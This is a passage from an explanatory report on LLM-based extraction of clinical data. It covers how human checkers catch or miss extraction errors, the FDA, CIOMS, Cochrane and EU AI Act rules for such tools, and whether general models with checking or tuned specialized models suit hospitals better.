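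Checking can also expose errors in the reference labels. *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* compares a tuned encoder with prompted generative models at finding where lung cancer had spread. Many apparent errors came from the registry's labels or from gaps in the available notes. The encoder, which was trained on those labels, did less well on spread to the brain, which had few training examples and which doctors often describe indirectly.

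Some data fields need less checking than others. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, a preregistered test on 300 German radiology reports, every locally run LLM was about as good as the human extractors (statistically "noninferior") at recording which organs had metastases. All of them were worse than people at classifying the response to treatment. Recording metastases mostly means finding a stated fact, while classifying response requires judging change over time.

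People often check a model's output by comparing each extracted item with the note. This exposes invented items and wrong details but not omissions, because an omitted drug leaves nothing to compare. Missed items made up half of the errors that Schwethelm and colleagues counted, so even a perfect checker who looked only at the listed items would have caught at most the other half. Finding missed items requires reading the note, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

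Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every record, but it suits research datasets better than patient care. The Korean breast cancer study checked a sample of 50. Even if a sample that size contained no errors, as many as 6% of all records could still be faulty, since a 6% error rate would produce an error-free sample about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

People also miss errors when they check a model's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily, and the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together regulators, companies and researchers, warns in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) that good test results can make it worse. If a model is 95% accurate per drug and a checker catches four out of five of its errors, accuracy rises to 99%, but about one ten-drug list in ten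 would still contain a mistake.

### Which rules apply

The same extraction software can fall under different rules, depending on what people do with its output.

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on that exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not process medical images or signals (Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must work with medical information such as patient data, and it must support a clinician's decision without driving it (the training provider CITI Program). Clinicians must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support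 (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026, quotes the wording).

A program that only turns notes into a research table makes no recommendations about patients, so it is probably not a medical device. The criteria would matter if it read the note about amlodipine and swollen ankles and advised the doctor to stop the drug. The doctor would need to see the sentences the advice was based on, which would be difficult if the program gave only a table of extracted values without links to the note. The FDA generally treats software that gives such advice directly to patients as a device.

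The US FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft with nonbinding recommendations. It covers AI that finds or processes reports of harm from drugs already on sale. It excludes AI that only makes internal work more efficient and does not affect patient safety or the reliability of a study.

The FDA proposes seven steps for assessing a model, from defining the question to deciding whether the model is adequate for it. The amount of evidence should match the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one FDA example, a model checks how full drug vials are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. The risk is medium because a wrong answer could do serious harm, but the decision does not depend on the model alone.

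By the same reasoning, a model that fills in a form for staff who read every safety report would carry a medium risk, and one that decides on its own which reports mention a harm would carry a high risk. Drug companies remain responsible for their safety reporting whatever technology they use.

For drug-safety work elsewhere, the CIOMS report offers expert consensus, not law. One of its eight worked examples is the use of LLMs to extract data from case reports. It recommends setting the amount of human oversight by risk and distinguishes two forms, which RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI* quotes. With a "human in the loop", a person makes the decision together with the software, while with a "human on the loop", a person checks the software's result.

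CIOMS advises particular caution with generative models, because they can invent convincing answers and may give different outputs for the same input. It also warns that a poor system can create more manual work than it saves.

**Systematic reviews.** In 2025, Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and three other review organizations issued a joint position statement on AI. The statement accepts the use of AI if reviewers can show that it does not undermine the rigor of their methods. Reviewers keep full responsibility, must supervise the AI, and should report any use in which it makes or suggests judgments. Choosing which of several results in a trial report to enter in a table is such a judgment. The human-verified process that Gartlehner and colleagues tested fits this position.

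The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk classes. CIOMS gives AI-based medical software as an example of the high-risk class. Requirements for that class include good training and test data, activity logs, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. An extraction tool whose output guides a patient's treatment could count as a medical device and be high-risk, while one used only for research would usually fall outside that class. CIOMS recommends assessing each drug-safety system separately, with legal advice if needed.

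The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

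### General models with checking, or tuned specialized ones?

The main argument for a general model with human checking is flexibility. A team can add a field by writing a definition, and the Korean researchers developed their whole prompt in two days. General models also keep improving without any work by the hospital, as GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 show. If a person has to verify the record anyway, as in a cancer registry or a systematic review, a few more points of F1 may not justify months of labelling.

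Checking the output may take too long or be too unreliable. A checker has to read the whole note to find omissions, and may miss other mistakes because of automation bias. Nobody could check 153,000 records a day. The importance of the gap between models therefore depends mainly on how much of the output people have time to read. The choice of model mainly affects how long checking takes if they can read nearly all of it, but the model's own accuracy matters most if they can read very little.

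Tuned specialized models are attractive in that second case. They learn the local annotation rules, find more of the entities in most direct comparisons, run quickly on modest hardware and keep patient data inside the hospital. An encoder also produces the same labels each time it processes the same note.

The objection to tuned models is that their gains are mostly limited to the kind of text and task they were tuned on. They usually do worse on unfamiliar notes, and most of what the Portuguese encoder marked was wrong. Each new field needs more labeled examples, and rare findings may never have enough. The advantage also shrinks when the task is to interpret a passage rather than mark exact words, as in the lung cancer study.

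A hospital can combine small tuned models with an LLM. *Domain-specific versus general large language models* describes a system in which the small models handle the easy cases and pass only the hardest to the LLM. It raised F1 by an average of 2.4 points over the small models alone, and similar designs cut the cost of using an LLM by 80 to 90%. The tests used general extraction datasets, not hospital notes. The system also depends on the small model assigning low confidence to difficult cases, because an entity that it misses with high confidence never reaches the LLM.

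F1 comparisons can't settle which model to use, because they don't account for the people who check the output. Fuchs and colleagues propose a more useful experiment for cancer registries, in which some registrars work with an LLM's suggestions, others work as usual, and researchers compare their time, accuracy and cost. Adding a third group that works with a tuned model's suggestions would test both arguments.
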